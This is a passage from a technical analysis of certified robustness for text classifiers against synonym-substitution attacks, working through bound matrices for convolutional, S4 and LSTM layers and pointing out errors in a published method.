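| Word 1, first synonym | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| Word 1, second synonym | (0.3, 0) | 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.06 |
| Word 2, only synonym | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.24 |

The second synonym of word 1 is further from the original than the first, but its bound on the output change is half as large because it moves only along the less sensitive coordinate. The largest total bound is 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.36, so the text is certified if its margin is 0.5. With a margin of 0.3 the test is inconclusive, but it still certifies that no single swap changes the label, because the largest bound for one swap is 0.24.

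Cruder versions of the calculation give higher limits. One version puts a box around each word and its synonyms and uses the largest shift in each coordinate. For word 1 that is (0.3, 0.2), although neither synonym shifts both coordinates that far. This shift contributes 0.16, which raises the total to 0.40. The Lipschitz version multiplies the length of the longest possible shift, 0.54, by the length of the vector of all four sensitivities, 0.76, which gives 0.41. A text with a margin of 0.38 would pass only the word-by-word test.

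A margin of 0.3 is undecided because the sensitivities don't include the signs of the coefficients. For example, the test gives the same answer for two linear models with these sensitivities, although a variant can change the label in only one of them. In model A, the margin changes at each position by −0.2 times the first coordinate's shift and −0.5 times the second's. The worst variant lowers the margin by the full 0.36, from 0.3 to −0.06, and the label changes. In model B, the first coefficient is +0.2 instead. The worst variant lowers the margin by 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.24, which leaves 0.06, so no variant changes the label.

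A successful attack can be used to check any such calculation. The five swaps in the review about funeral directors lowered the margin from 0.90 to −0.03, a drop of 0.93. If these swaps belong to the substitution set, a correct limit for that review must be at least 0.93. A smaller value would mean there is a mistake in the matrix or the code.

### Why safe texts fail the test

Model B fails only because of the discarded signs. Signs also get lost when features are combined. Suppose two features both rise by 1 when a coordinate rises by 1, and the head adds the first feature to the margin and subtracts the second. The margin doesn't change, but the combined sensitivity is 2.

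Zhang and colleagues keep the signs by computing a lower and an upper limit for each derivative. In a network with one hidden layer, a derivative is a sum over the hidden units, each of which contributes the product of two weights times the slope of its activation function. For the upper limit, they multiply the positive products by the highest possible slope and the negative products by the lowest. For the lower limit, they do the reverse. With two units, products of 1 and −1, and slopes between 0.5 and 1, the derivative must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding up absolute values would only place it between −2 and 2.

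Signed limits would fit into the margin test without making the search harder. If the derivative of the margin with respect to coordinate j lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, a shift δⱼ lowers the margin by at most the larger of −lⱼδⱼ and −uⱼδⱼ. These amounts still add up across coordinates, so 1,600 evaluations are still enough. When both amounts are negative, the shift is certain to raise the margin, and the test can use that increase to offset losses from other coordinates. For model B the limit would be exactly 0.24. Computing the signed limits takes extra work. For a network with H layers, Zhang and colleagues' recursive algorithm takes up to H times as long as a simpler one, but it gives Lipschitz constants up to a hundred times smaller.

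Even with signs, each limit is a worst case over the whole domain, and different derivatives can reach their worst cases at different inputs. For example, in the output ga + (1 − g)b, a gate g between 0 and 1 sets how much of each input passes through. The slope is g with respect to a and 1 − g with respect to b. Either slope can be as large as 1, but they always add up to 1. If a and b both rise by 0.5 and g stays fixed, the output rises by 0.5, while the bound on the change is 1. With 200 inputs rising equally and gates that sum to 1, the bound would be 200 times the true change. Max-pooling in the convolutional network has a similar effect.

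Computing the exact maximum would remove this looseness, but no known method can do that efficiently for every network. Zhang and colleagues note that finding the largest possible sum of absolute derivatives is NP-complete even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

Longer texts are also harder to certify. Each replaceable word adds zero or more to the bound on how far substitutions can reduce the margin, and the margin must exceed the total. Suppose the worst synonym of each word adds 0.02. A margin of 2.59, which corresponds to a probability of 93% with two classes, is then enough for 129 replaceable words. With 200 such words, the total is 4, and the classifier would have to assign the predicted class a probability above 98.2%. If each word added 0.05, that probability would have to be above 99.995%.

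How quickly the total grows depends on the text and the model. Words without synonyms add nothing to it, and Jia and colleagues found no synonyms for 24,389 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary. Some models also become less sensitive to each word as the text gets longer. One of Jia and colleagues' classifiers first averages the word vectors, so each word in a 200-word review has only 1/200 of the weight, and the total need not grow with length.

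La Malfa and colleagues used other bounding methods to compare how far a single word's vector could move with a guarantee of safety and how far away the nearest known harmful replacement was. For networks that read film reviews as 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the guaranteed safe distance averaged 0.018 of the diameter of the embedding space. The nearest harmful replacement their search found was 0.951 of the diameter away on average, counting words for which it found none as 1. Part of the gap may come from harmful words the search missed. The gap is also wider because the guarantee covers every point within the safe distance, including points that aren't words.

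### How far apart synonyms are

A word substitution replaces one vector with another. In a given direction, the bound on how much this can change the output is proportional to the distance between the two vectors, and the vectors of different words are not close together.

In *$d_X$-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied a method that hides private information in text by adding random noise to a word's vector and outputting the word nearest to the result. In tests on 5,000 words, the method nearly always returned either the original word or a distant one, and rarely one of the 100 nearest neighbours, although one would expect moderate noise to produce synonyms. They attribute this to the empty space around each word, since the nearest neighbour is far away and the next ones are only slightly further. The distance to the nearest neighbour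 also increases with the number of dimensions. They compare such a word to Hawaii, because a point moved at random from Hawaii usually lands in the ocean, where the nearest US state is still Hawaii.

*Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) reports an average distance of 8.54 between words in the GloVe vectors used to initialise its models. Synonyms should be closer than words in general, but this average is 17 times the radius of 0.5 that Bouri and Saoud use to define their substitution sets, which raises the question of where that radius comes from.

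Alzantot and colleagues chose k = 8 and d = 0.5 for their attack. They measured distance in GloVe vectors after counter-fitting, which adjusts the vectors so that synonyms move together and antonyms move apart. The attack uses these vectors only to choose substitutes, and they are "independent of the embeddings used by victim models". Later work kept this arrangement. Jia and colleagues also take neighbours from counter-fitted vectors, while their classifier uses ordinary GloVe. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) and Yang, Wang and He both set the radius of 0.5 in counter-fitted GloVe.

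Bouri and Saoud mention only "the GloVe embedding space". If they mean ordinary GloVe, most words probably have no neighbour within 0.5, so the substitution sets would be nearly empty. If they mean counter-fitted GloVe, the sets are reasonable, but 0.5 no longer limits how far a swap moves the classifier's input.

Under the second reading, a certificate may have to cover much larger changes. Suppose a typical synonym lies at a quarter of the average distance, about 2.1. Then 200 swaps can move a review by about 30, compared with 7.1 at a radius of 0.5. A swap in the same direction with the same sensitivities would add more than four times as much to the bound on the output change. It could add even more, because longer jumps need a larger domain, which can raise the sensitivities. A box that extends 0.5 around each GloVe vector might also leave out the synonyms, and a matrix computed on that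 box would not apply to them. One has to build the box from the vectors the classifier receives as input.

The radius used in counter-fitted vectors varies between sources. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) notes that these vectors typically have length 1, so a limit on distance is equivalent to a limit on cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors), because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. Wang and colleagues describe the synonyms of Alzantot and colleagues as having a cosine of at least 0.8, which is not equivalent to a distance of at most 0.5. TextAttack, one of the two software packages that Bouri and Saoud used to run attacks, limits the mean squared error to 0.5, which in this literature means the squared distance.

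| Source | Stated limit | Largest distance | Smallest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | Distance 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| Wang and colleagues | Cosine 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| TextAttack | Squared distance 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

A certificate for the first set doesn't cover all the words that the other two sets allow. A certificate for insertions and deletions has to be based on the number of edits, as Levenshtein distance is, because the shift δ is not defined for texts of different lengths.

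### Moving synonyms closer together

The limit depends directly on the distances between synonyms, so changing the embeddings to bring synonyms closer together can also reduce it. Halving every distance halves the amount each swap adds to the limit, if the sensitivities stay the same.

Wang and colleagues tested this idea with interval bound propagation. They trained the embeddings to bring each word closer to its synonyms while keeping other words at a distance. For a convolutional network on IMDB, certified accuracy rose from 76.73% to 84.78%. The best result came from measuring distance as the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. Euclidean distance gave 81.47%, and the largest single difference gave only 60.60%. The growth bound limit is itself a weighted sum of absolute differences, so the summed distance would probably suit it best too, though their experiment did not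 include growth bounds.

The chains of neighbours that link "good" to "bad" limit how closely training can pull synonyms together. When Wang and colleagues weakened the part of the training that keeps other words apart, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell sharply. Words with several senses are especially difficult. In embeddings that Yang, Wang and He trained with a similar aim, the average distance from "substantial" was 0.0004 to one group of its synonyms, 3.85 to another, and 6.69 to a group of unrelated words. A certificate would have to allow for very little change in the embedding for swaps within the first group, but much more for a swap into the second.

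## Computing the matrix for convolutional, state space and LSTM layers

Every test in the previous section requires a valid matrix M. Bouri and Saoud derive a formula for M for each of three types of layer. For a convolutional layer or an S4 cell, the formula contains only the trained weights. For an LSTM cell, it also includes limits on the cell's inputs, and changing these limits can change an entry of M a hundredfold.

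### Convolution with max-pooling

Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, described the type of convolutional classifier that Bouri and Saoud use. Its main component is the filter, a set of weights for a short window of neighbouring words. A filter for three words has 3 × 300 = 900 weights. It slides along the text and computes a score at each position t:

z(t) = b + Σₗ Σⱼ w(l, j) · v(t + l, j).

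Here v(p, j) is coordinate j of the vector of word p, b is a constant, and w(l, j) is the filter's weight for coordinate j at position l in the window, where l runs from 0 to k − 1 for a window of k words. An activation function such as ReLU then acts on each score, and max-pooling keeps only the largest result, so each filter produces one feature regardless of the text's length. With 128 filters for each of the window lengths 3, 4 and 5, the layer has 384 features.

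Suppose one window has the largest score. A small change to a word outside this window doesn't affect the feature. For the word at place l inside the window, the derivative of the feature with respect to coordinate j is w(l, j) times the slope of the activation function. That slope is at most 1 for ReLU and tanh, so the derivative is at most |w(l, j)| in absolute value.

The winning window differs from text to text, so a bound for all inputs has to allow for a word being at any place in it. Proposition 4 therefore gives coordinate j of each word the entry

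maxₗ |w(l, j)|.

The first and last few words of a text can't be in every position in a window, so their maximum covers fewer weights. Suppose a text has six words with one coordinate each, and the filter's weights are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.3. The first word can only be at the start of a window, so its entry is 0.2. The entry is 0.5 for each of the next four words and 0.3 for the last.

In the formula Bouri and Saoud print, an indexing mistake makes the maximum move through the text one coordinate at a time instead of one word at a time. Taken literally, the formula for a three-word filter gives all 300 coordinates of every word from the fourth onwards the same entry, the largest weight anywhere in the filter. This is still a valid bound, but it no longer distinguishes sensitive coordinates from insensitive ones. The formula also refers to weights for a fourth and fifth word, which a three-word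 filter doesn't have. In their 2026 paper, Bouri and colleagues correctly explain in words that the derivative is nonzero only if the word lies in the winning window, so the bound has to cover every position that window could have.

Away from the ends of the text, all words share the same entries, so a program needs to store only 300 numbers per filter. Bouri and Saoud's program apparently does this. They report that the entries for a network trained without their penalty add up to 10,475, an average of 0.09 over 384 × 300 entries. If the total included a separate copy for each of the 512 word positions they allow, the average would be 0.0002, which is implausibly small for the largest weights in a filter. A certificate, however, needs the separate copies, because Proposition 1 adds up the changes at all positions.

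### What the sum over words costs

With ReLU, each entry is as small as possible. If the word vectors in one window are large multiples of the filter's weights, that window has the largest output, and the feature changes at the rate w(l, j). The bound becomes loose only when Proposition 1 sums the entries, because the matrix has nonzero entries for every word in the text, while at any single input only the words in the window with the largest output have nonzero derivatives.

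A better bound follows from a simple property of the maximum. If no window's value changes by more than a certain amount, the largest value can't change by more than that amount either. So the feature changes by at most

maxₜ Σₗ Σⱼ |w(l, j)| · |δ(t + l, j)|,

where δ(p, j) is the shift in coordinate j of word p. This sum covers only the k words of one window.

Suppose the text has 200 words, the filter covers three, and swapping any word adds the same amount u at every position in the window. The window bound is 3u, while Proposition 1 gives 200u, about 67 times as large. For windows of four and five words, it is 50 and 40 times as large. The gap is much larger if all of the filter's weight is on the middle word of its window. Swaps can then change the winning window's value by at most u, but Proposition 1 sums over 198 words and gives 198u.

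The bound can be loose even for a few swaps. The attack on the funeral directors review changed five words, no two of which fit in the same five-word window. Each feature therefore changes by at most the effect of one swap, but Proposition 1 adds up the effects of all five.

If the same factor applies to every feature, it also applies to the limit on the margin. In the earlier example, 200 replaceable words that each add 0.02 give a limit of 4. For three-word filters with equal weights at each position, the window bound would reduce that limit to 0.06, well below the margin of 2.59.

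The window bound needs a longer search because the worst synonym for a word can be different for each filter and each position in the window. For 200 words with eight synonyms each, the search takes about 2.5 million evaluations for 384 filters, instead of 1,600. Choosing synonyms separately for each filter also makes the bound slightly less accurate, since a real text can contain only one synonym in each position.

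Interval bound propagation can give a tighter bound because it uses the scores themselves. Suppose the winning window has a score of 2.0 that can change by 0.1, while another window has a score of 0.5 that can change by 1.0. The second window can reach only 1.5, so it can't win, and the feature changes by at most 0.1. The window bound would allow a change of 1.0. Interval bound propagation gets 0.1 by computing a lower and an upper limit for each window's score, then taking the largest lower limit and the largest upper limit.

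### The S4 cell

S4 belongs to the family of state space models. It reads the text word by word and uses a list of numbers, called the state, as its memory. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, start from two equations in continuous time:

h′(t) = A h(t) + B v(t)

y(t) = C h(t) + D v(t).

Here v is the input, h is the state, y is the output, and A, B, C and D are matrices of trained weights. Since a text consists of separate words, the model then replaces continuous time with steps of length Δ. This changes A and B into

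Ã = (I − Δ/2 · A)⁻¹ (I + Δ/2 · A)

B̃ = (I − Δ/2 · A)⁻¹ Δ B,

where I is the identity matrix. At word t, the cell computes the new state hₜ = Ã hₜ₋₁ + B̃ vₜ and the output yₜ = C hₜ + D vₜ. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

yₜ = CÃ hₜ₋₁ + (CB̃ + D) vₜ.

A state space layer's output is a weighted sum of its inputs with fixed weights, so its derivatives equal those weights at every input. The bounds in Proposition 3 are therefore the absolute values of the entries of CB̃ + D for the current word and of CÃ for the previous state. These are the smallest bounds that hold for all inputs.

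For example, take single numbers in place of the matrices, with A = −1, B = 1, C = 2, D = −0.1 and Δ = 0.5. Then Ã = 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6 and B̃ = 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4, so yₜ = 1.2 hₜ₋₁ + 0.7 vₜ. The entry for the state is 1.2 and the entry for the word is 0.7. The word's entry is the sum of CB̃ = 0.8 and D = −0.1, which partly cancel. Taking absolute values before adding would give 0.9 instead.

The matrix also depends on the step length Δ. With Δ = 1 in the same example, the entry for the word rises to 1.23 and the entry for the state falls to 0.67, so the cell depends more on the current word and less on its memory. Bouri and Saoud call Δ fixed but list it among the trained parameters, so the matrix has to be recomputed during training.

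Most entries of the matrix are zero. As Bouri and Saoud describe it, the cell processes each coordinate of the word vector separately, using a different part of the state for each. If each part has d numbers, each output depends only on one coordinate of the current word and the d numbers in the matching part of the previous state, so each row has at most 1 + d nonzero entries.

A, B and C contain complex numbers, so the bars in the formula must stand for the modulus, the length of a complex number. If a program uses only the real part of the output, its derivative can be smaller than the formula gives. For example, if CB̃ = 0.3 + 0.4i and D = 0, the modulus is 0.5, but a real change in the word changes the real part of the output at a rate of only 0.3. Many S4 programs also store only one state from each complex conjugate pair and double the real part to compensate. The matrix entry must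 then include the factor of two, or it may be too small.

The formula covers only the linear cell, and a classifier made entirely of such cells would be linear in the word vectors. Gu, Goel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Structured State Spaces* that linearity makes the cell fast to compute, and that nonlinear steps between the layers let a deep model represent nonlinear behaviour. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025) describes each layer of a deep S4 network as consisting of a state space model, a nonlinear function applied to each number separately, and a linear transformation.

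Both of these extra steps change the matrix. If the nonlinear function has a slope of at most s and the linear transformation has weight matrix W, then s · |W| · M is a growth bound matrix for the layer, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The slope bound s can be greater than 1, and is about 1.13 for GELU, a common smooth alternative to ReLU. The linear transformation mixes the separately processed coordinates, so the layer's matrix can be full even though the cell's matrix is mostly zero.

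### The LSTM cell

An LSTM cell has two memories, the hidden state h and the cell state c. In the experiments, each is a list of 64 numbers per reading direction. Each position in these lists is called a unit and has four gates. Each gate first computes its pre-activation T, a weighted sum of the current word's 300 coordinates and the previous hidden state's 64 numbers, plus a constant.

Three of the gates then apply the sigmoid σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 1. They are the forget gate f = σ(T_f), the input gate I = σ(T_I) and the output gate o = σ(T_o). The fourth, the cell gate g = tanh(T_g), lies between −1 and 1. The unit then computes

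cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + I · g

hₜ = o · tanh(cₜ).

If f is near 1, the unit keeps most of its old cell state, and if I is near 1, it adds most of the new value g. The cell takes the word vector vₜ, the hidden state hₜ₋₁ and the cell state cₜ₋₁ as inputs and outputs hₜ. Its matrix therefore has 64 rows, one for each entry of hₜ, and 300 + 64 + 64 = 428 columns, one for each entry of the inputs. Earlier words affect this cell only through hₜ₋₁ and cₜ₋₁.

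Consider one unit and one coordinate v of the word vector, and let θ_f, θ_I, θ_g and θ_o be the weights of v in the four pre-activations. The coordinate affects hₜ both through the output gate and through the cell state. By the product rule,

∂hₜ/∂v = θ_o · σ′(T_o) · tanh(cₜ) + o · tanh′(cₜ) · ∂cₜ/∂v.

The derivative of the cell state has one term for each of the other gates:

∂cₜ/∂v = θ_f · σ′(T_f) · cₜ₋₁ + θ_I · σ′(T_I) · g + θ_g · I · tanh′(T_g).

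For a number in the previous hidden state, the formulas are the same, with that number's weights in place of the θs. The previous cell state has a simpler derivative, because it doesn't enter the gates:

∂hₜ/∂cₜ₋₁ = o · f · tanh′(cₜ).

This last formula applies only within a unit, because each unit multiplies its own old cell state by its own forget gate. The cell states of the other 63 units have no effect on the result. However, Proposition 2, as Bouri and Saoud state it, puts the same value in all 64 columns of each row. The matrix is still valid, but 4,032 of these 4,096 entries, those off the diagonal, could be zero.

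### From input limits to entries

To bound these derivatives, Bouri and Saoud start from a lower and an upper limit for each input, and derive limits for each part of the formulas. Their Algorithms 1, 2 and 3 produce the entries for the word vector, the hidden state and the cell state. Algorithms 4 and 5 bound the derivatives of cₜ that the first two need. In a workable order, the steps are:

1. Bound the four pre-activations. For the upper limit of a weighted sum, use an input's upper limit if its weight is positive and its lower limit if its weight is negative. For the lower limit, do the reverse.
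2. Bound the gates and their slopes. The sigmoid and tanh always increase, so their limits are at the ends of the interval. Their slopes peak at zero, where they are 1/4 and 1, and fall on both sides. The largest slope is thus the peak if the interval contains zero, and otherwise the slope at the end nearer zero. The smallest slope is always at one of the ends.
3. Combine these limits to bound the derivatives of cₜ (Algorithms 4 and 5).
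4. Bound cₜ itself. Compute it at the centre of the domain and apply Proposition 1, using the derivative limits from step 3.
5. Multiply and add the intervals to bound the derivatives of hₜ, and keep the larger absolute value of the two ends (Algorithms 1 to 3).

Algorithm 4 is circular as printed, because it bounds cₜ before the derivatives of cₜ, but the bound on cₜ depends on those derivatives. Bounding the derivatives first easily fixes this, since the formula for ∂cₜ/∂v uses the old cell state cₜ₋₁, whose limits are given, and not cₜ.

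Bouri and Saoud's formula for step 4 also has two flaws. It multiplies each derivative by the full width of the input's interval, but the interval extends only half that width on either side of its centre. This is safe but makes the range for cₜ twice as wide as necessary. The formula also omits the absolute value of the derivatives, so if a derivative is −1 and the interval has width 1, the "lower" limit is 1 above the value at the centre and the "upper" limit is 1 below it.

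### A cell with one unit

The whole calculation fits on a page for a cell with one unit and a word vector with one coordinate. Write h and c for the previous hidden and cell states, and suppose that

T_f = T_o = v + h, T_I = h − v and T_g = 2v.

Let v lie between 0 and 0.4, h between −0.2 and 0.2, and c between 0 and 1. The first two steps then give these limits:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
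|---|---|---|
| T_f and T_o | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| T_I | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| T_g | 0 | 0.8 |
| f and o | 0.450 | 0.646 |
| I | 0.354 | 0.550 |
| g | 0 | 0.664 |
| Slope of the sigmoid in f, I and o | 0.229 | 0.250 |
| Slope of tanh in g | 0.559 | 1 |

The third step bounds the derivatives of cₜ. The derivative with respect to v is the sum of three terms, one from each gate. The forget gate's term lies between 0 and 0.25. The input gate has weight −1, so its term lies between −0.166 and 0. The cell gate has weight 2, so its term lies between 2 × 0.354 × 0.559 = 0.396 and 2 × 0.550 × 1 = 1.100. The sum lies between 0.23 and 1.35. Similarly, the derivative with respect to h lies between 0 and 0.416. The derivative with respect to c is f, which is at most 0.646.

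At the centre of the domain (v = 0.2, h = 0 and c = 0.5), the new cell state is 0.446. It can differ from this by at most 1.35 × 0.2 + 0.416 × 0.2 + 0.646 × 0.5 = 0.676, so it lies between −0.23 and 1.12. On this interval, tanh is at most 0.81, and its largest slope is 1 because the interval contains zero.

The last step gives the upper limit for ∂hₜ/∂v:

0.25 × 0.81 + 0.646 × 1 × 1.35 = 1.07.

The lower limit is −0.02, so the entry for the word is 1.07. The entries for the previous hidden and cell states are 0.47 and 0.42.

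The true maximum of ∂hₜ/∂v on this domain is about 0.70, near v = 0, h = 0.2 and c = 0.7. The calculation gives a higher number because it combines values that can't occur together: the output gate is largest at v = 0.4, but the slope of tanh in the cell gate is largest at v = 0. Halving the range of v, repeating the calculation for each half and keeping the larger result lowers the entry to 0.98. This doesn't work well for a real cell, because halving the range of all 428 inputs would produce 2⁴²⁸ boxes.

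The bound on the cell state is also loose. None of the three derivatives of cₜ is negative on this domain, so cₜ never falls when an input rises. Its exact range is therefore from 0, at the three lower limits, to 0.945, at the three upper limits. Using this range would lower the entry only slightly, to 1.06. Using the full widths in the printed formula raises it to 1.11.

A more serious mistake is that Algorithm 4, as printed, uses the slope of the sigmoid for the cell gate, which applies tanh. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so this makes the largest term in the example four times too small. The entry for the word becomes 0.52, below the true derivative of 0.70, so the matrix is invalid. The formulas in Bouri and Saoud's proof use the correct slope, so a program that follows the proof avoids this mistake.

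### Where the input limits come from

The one-unit example took the limits on v, h and c as given. All five of Bouri and Saoud's algorithms also take these limits as inputs, but neither the 2025 paper nor the 2026 extension states the values used. Someone with the same trained weights could therefore compute a different matrix.

Limits on the word vector are the easiest to find. Bouri and Saoud keep the embeddings fixed during training, so the smallest and largest values of each coordinate over the vocabulary define a box that contains every word's vector. For a certificate, the smaller box around one word and its synonyms is enough.

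The range of the hidden state needs no calculation either. Each entry is a number between 0 and 1 times a number between −1 and 1, so it always lies between −1 and 1.

The cell state has no such fixed limits. The forget gate can keep almost all of the old value, and the other two gates can add almost 1 to it, so the cell state can grow by up to 1 in size with each word. It starts at zero, so it can be as large as 511 before the last word of a 512-word review. Limiting the forget gate f gives a smaller bound only if the limit is well below 1. If f never exceeds 0.9, the cell state stays below 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If instead each of the 64 numbers in the hidden state has a weight of 0.1 in the forget gate, together they can raise T_f to 6.4, which allows f to reach 0.998. The bound is then about 600, which is larger than the 511 found by counting words.

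Such a wide interval makes the matrix almost useless. If h ranges from −1 to 1 and c from −511 to 511 in the one-unit cell, the entry for the word rises from 1.07 to about 104. Nearly all of the increase comes from the term θ_f · σ′(T_f) · cₜ₋₁, where the calculation multiplies the largest cell state by the largest slope of the forget gate.

Bouri and Saoud almost certainly used a narrower interval. They report that the matrix entries for the final hidden state of an LSTM trained without the penalty add up to 96.5. If the interval allowed cell states of up to 511, each word coordinate's entry would be at least about 64 times the size of its forget gate weight, as long as the intervals for T_f and T_o contain zero. For the entries to add up to only 96.5, the 19,200 such weights in one direction would need an average size of at most 0.00008, and the words would barely affect the forget gate.

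A narrow interval is harmless if the matrix is used only as a training penalty, but a certificate requires proof that the states stay inside the interval. Recording the range of cell states on the training texts doesn't prove this, because an altered text might produce a state outside that range, and the matrix wouldn't cover that text.

A different calculation avoids the limit on the cell state altogether. The slope of the forget gate's sigmoid is f(1 − f), and the update rule for the cell state gives f · cₜ₋₁ = cₜ − I · g. Hence

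σ′(T_f) · cₜ₋₁ = (1 − f) · (cₜ − I · g),

and the size of the right-hand side is at most |cₜ| + 1. In the formula for ∂hₜ/∂v, the factor tanh′(cₜ) multiplies this term, and it shrinks quickly as |cₜ| grows. The product tanh′(cₜ) · (|cₜ| + 1) is never more than 1.20, a value it reaches when |cₜ| is about 0.38. So a large old cell state can't have a large effect through the forget gate. Either the new cell state is also large, and tanh is nearly flat there, or the forget gate is nearly closed, and its slope is tiny.

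For the other terms, it's enough to use the fixed ranges that Bouri and colleagues list in 2026, such as a slope between 0 and 1/4 for the sigmoid and between 0 and 1 for tanh. This gives the entry

¼|θ_o| + 1.2|θ_f| + ¼|θ_I| + |θ_g|

for a coordinate of the word vector. The entry for a number in the previous hidden state has the same form, with that number's weights. For the unit's own cell state the entry is 1. Like the convolutional and S4 matrices, this one depends only on the weights and holds for all real inputs.

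The next table compares the entry for the word in the one-unit cell under different limits. In the third row, the fixed ranges replace the first two steps of the procedure, so only the cell state needs a limit.

| Method | Limits on the inputs | Entry for the word |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum | v from 0 to 0.4, h within ±0.2, c from 0 to 1 | 0.70 |
| Interval procedure | The same | 1.07 |
| Fixed ranges for gates and slopes | c within ±1 | 2.75 |
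| Interval procedure | v from 0 to 0.4, h within ±1, c within ±511 | 104 |
| Formula without a limit on the cell state | None | 3.70 |

If nothing is known about the states except the length of the text, the last formula is about 28 times tighter than the interval procedure. The interval procedure gives a smaller entry only when one can prove narrow limits on h and c. For a particular review, those limits must cover every state that the variants of the earlier words can produce, so one must compute them word by word from the start of the text.

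## From one cell to a whole sentence and a whole model

Each LSTM or S4 matrix in the previous section describes one cell, which reads one word, but a sentence passes through one cell per word. Bouri and Saoud classify a text from the last hidden state in each reading direction, and they bound only the cells that produce those two states. In a 200-word review, the last forward cell reads word 200 and the last backward cell reads word 1. The other 198 words affect these two cells only through the hidden and cell states, and Bouri and Saoud do not bound how far a swap can move those states.

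None of the five swaps in the funeral directors review changes the first or last word. In a BiLSTM, the word vectors entering the two bounded cells would therefore stay the same, and the attack would affect those cells only through the earlier states. A certificate has to bound every step from the changed word to the end of the text.

### Chaining the LSTM cells

Suppose the same LSTM reads a text and one of its variants. After word t, let eₜ be the list of absolute differences between the two runs, 64 for the hidden state and 64 for the cell state. Both runs start from the same state, so e₀ = 0. Applying Proposition 1 to one cell gives

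eₜ ≤ G eₜ₋₁ + V |δₜ|,

where δₜ is the shift in the vector of word t, and the inequality holds for each entry separately. G is a 128 × 128 matrix of limits on how the new states depend on the old ones, and V is a 128 × 300 matrix of limits on how they depend on the word. Bouri and Saoud's matrix already contains the rows for the hidden state. The rows for the cell state consist of derivative limits that their procedure needs anyway.

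After the first word, the error is at most V|δ₁|. The second cell multiplies this by G and adds V|δ₂|, and each later cell does the same. No entry of G is negative, so multiplying by G preserves the inequality. After N words,

e_N ≤ Σₜ G^(N−t) V |δₜ|.

The top 64 rows of G^(N−t) V are a growth bound matrix for the final hidden state with respect to word t. Placing these blocks side by side for all words gives a matrix for the whole forward pass. The margin test and the word-by-word search can use it without change. In the backward pass, word t passes through t − 1 further cells, so the exponent of G is t − 1.

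### Contraction and blow-up

The bound for a whole sentence now depends on the powers of G. Suppose for simplicity that G is a single number g and that each swap adds an error of u.

| g | One error after 200 steps | Total for swaps at all 200 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ u | 10u |
| 1 | u | 200u |
| 1.1 | 2 × 10⁸ u | 2 × 10⁹ u |

If g = 0.9, the total never exceeds 10u, however long the text is, but if g = 1.1, the bound is too large to be useful for a review of ordinary length.

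For a matrix G, the spectral radius, which is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, takes the place of g. If it is below 1, the powers of G shrink to zero, but they can grow at first. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9) has a spectral radius of 0.9, but the top right entry of its powers climbs to 3.9 before it falls. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, allow for this growth in their definition of a contracting model. After t steps, the distance between two runs that receive the same inputs from different starting states must be at most Kαᵗ times their initial distance, for some α below 1 and some K that may be large.

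The one-unit cell from the previous section shows how an LSTM can fail this test. On the same domain, where v is at most 0.4 and h stays within ±0.2, the limits computed there form this matrix G:

| | with respect to old h | with respect to old c |
|---|---|---|
| New h | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| New c | 0.42 | 0.65 |

The spectral radius is 0.985, so errors would shrink slowly from word to word if the same G applied at every step. That requires G's domain to be invariant, meaning that a state inside it stays inside whatever the next word is. The states don't stay within this domain. If v is 0.4 for every word and both states start at zero, h is 0.16 after the first word and 0.27 after the second.

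Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, find an invariant domain in rounds. They start from the fixed range of the hidden state, which limits the values the gates can take. If f is the largest forget gate value and a is the most that one word can add to the cell state, the cell state stays within a / (1 − f). This gives a smaller bound on the hidden state, which they use to start the next round.

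In the one-unit cell, the first round limits c to 2.45 and h to 0.79, and later rounds settle near 1.80 and 0.71. The spectral radius of G falls from 1.55 to 1.32, which is still above 1. A factor of 1.32 per step multiplies an error by about 10²⁴ over 200 steps.

Yet for some inputs, errors in the cell's state can shrink. If v is always 0.4, the states settle at h = 0.67 and c = 1.48, and a small error there shrinks by about 18% per word. The bound grows because it combines a large cell state with the slope of tanh at zero, which can't occur together. Computing a separate matrix for each step, from the states that the variants can reach at that word, would give a tighter bound. The bound for word t would then use the product of the matrices for all later steps instead of a power of G.

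### What a contracting LSTM can still read

Yoshihara and colleagues also replace the 128 differences with two numbers, the Euclidean lengths of the errors in the cell state and the hidden state, so their version of G is a 2 × 2 matrix. Its entries contain the operator norms of the weight matrices and the largest values of the gates. With the same limits on the gates, this matrix matches the one for the one-unit cell. If the matrix's spectral radius is below 1 in every layer, the LSTM is incrementally input-to-state stable, meaning that the gap between two runs is at most a decaying multiple of the initial gap plus an amount that depends on how much the inputs differ.

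They aim to make controllers recover from a brief run of faulty inputs. They define the recovery time as the number of steps from when the inputs agree again to when the outputs agree to within a chosen tolerance, and they derive an upper limit on it from the weights alone. For text, the recovery time would be the number of unchanged words needed after the last swap. If each word multiplies the error by 0.9, the error falls below 1% of its original size after 44 words.

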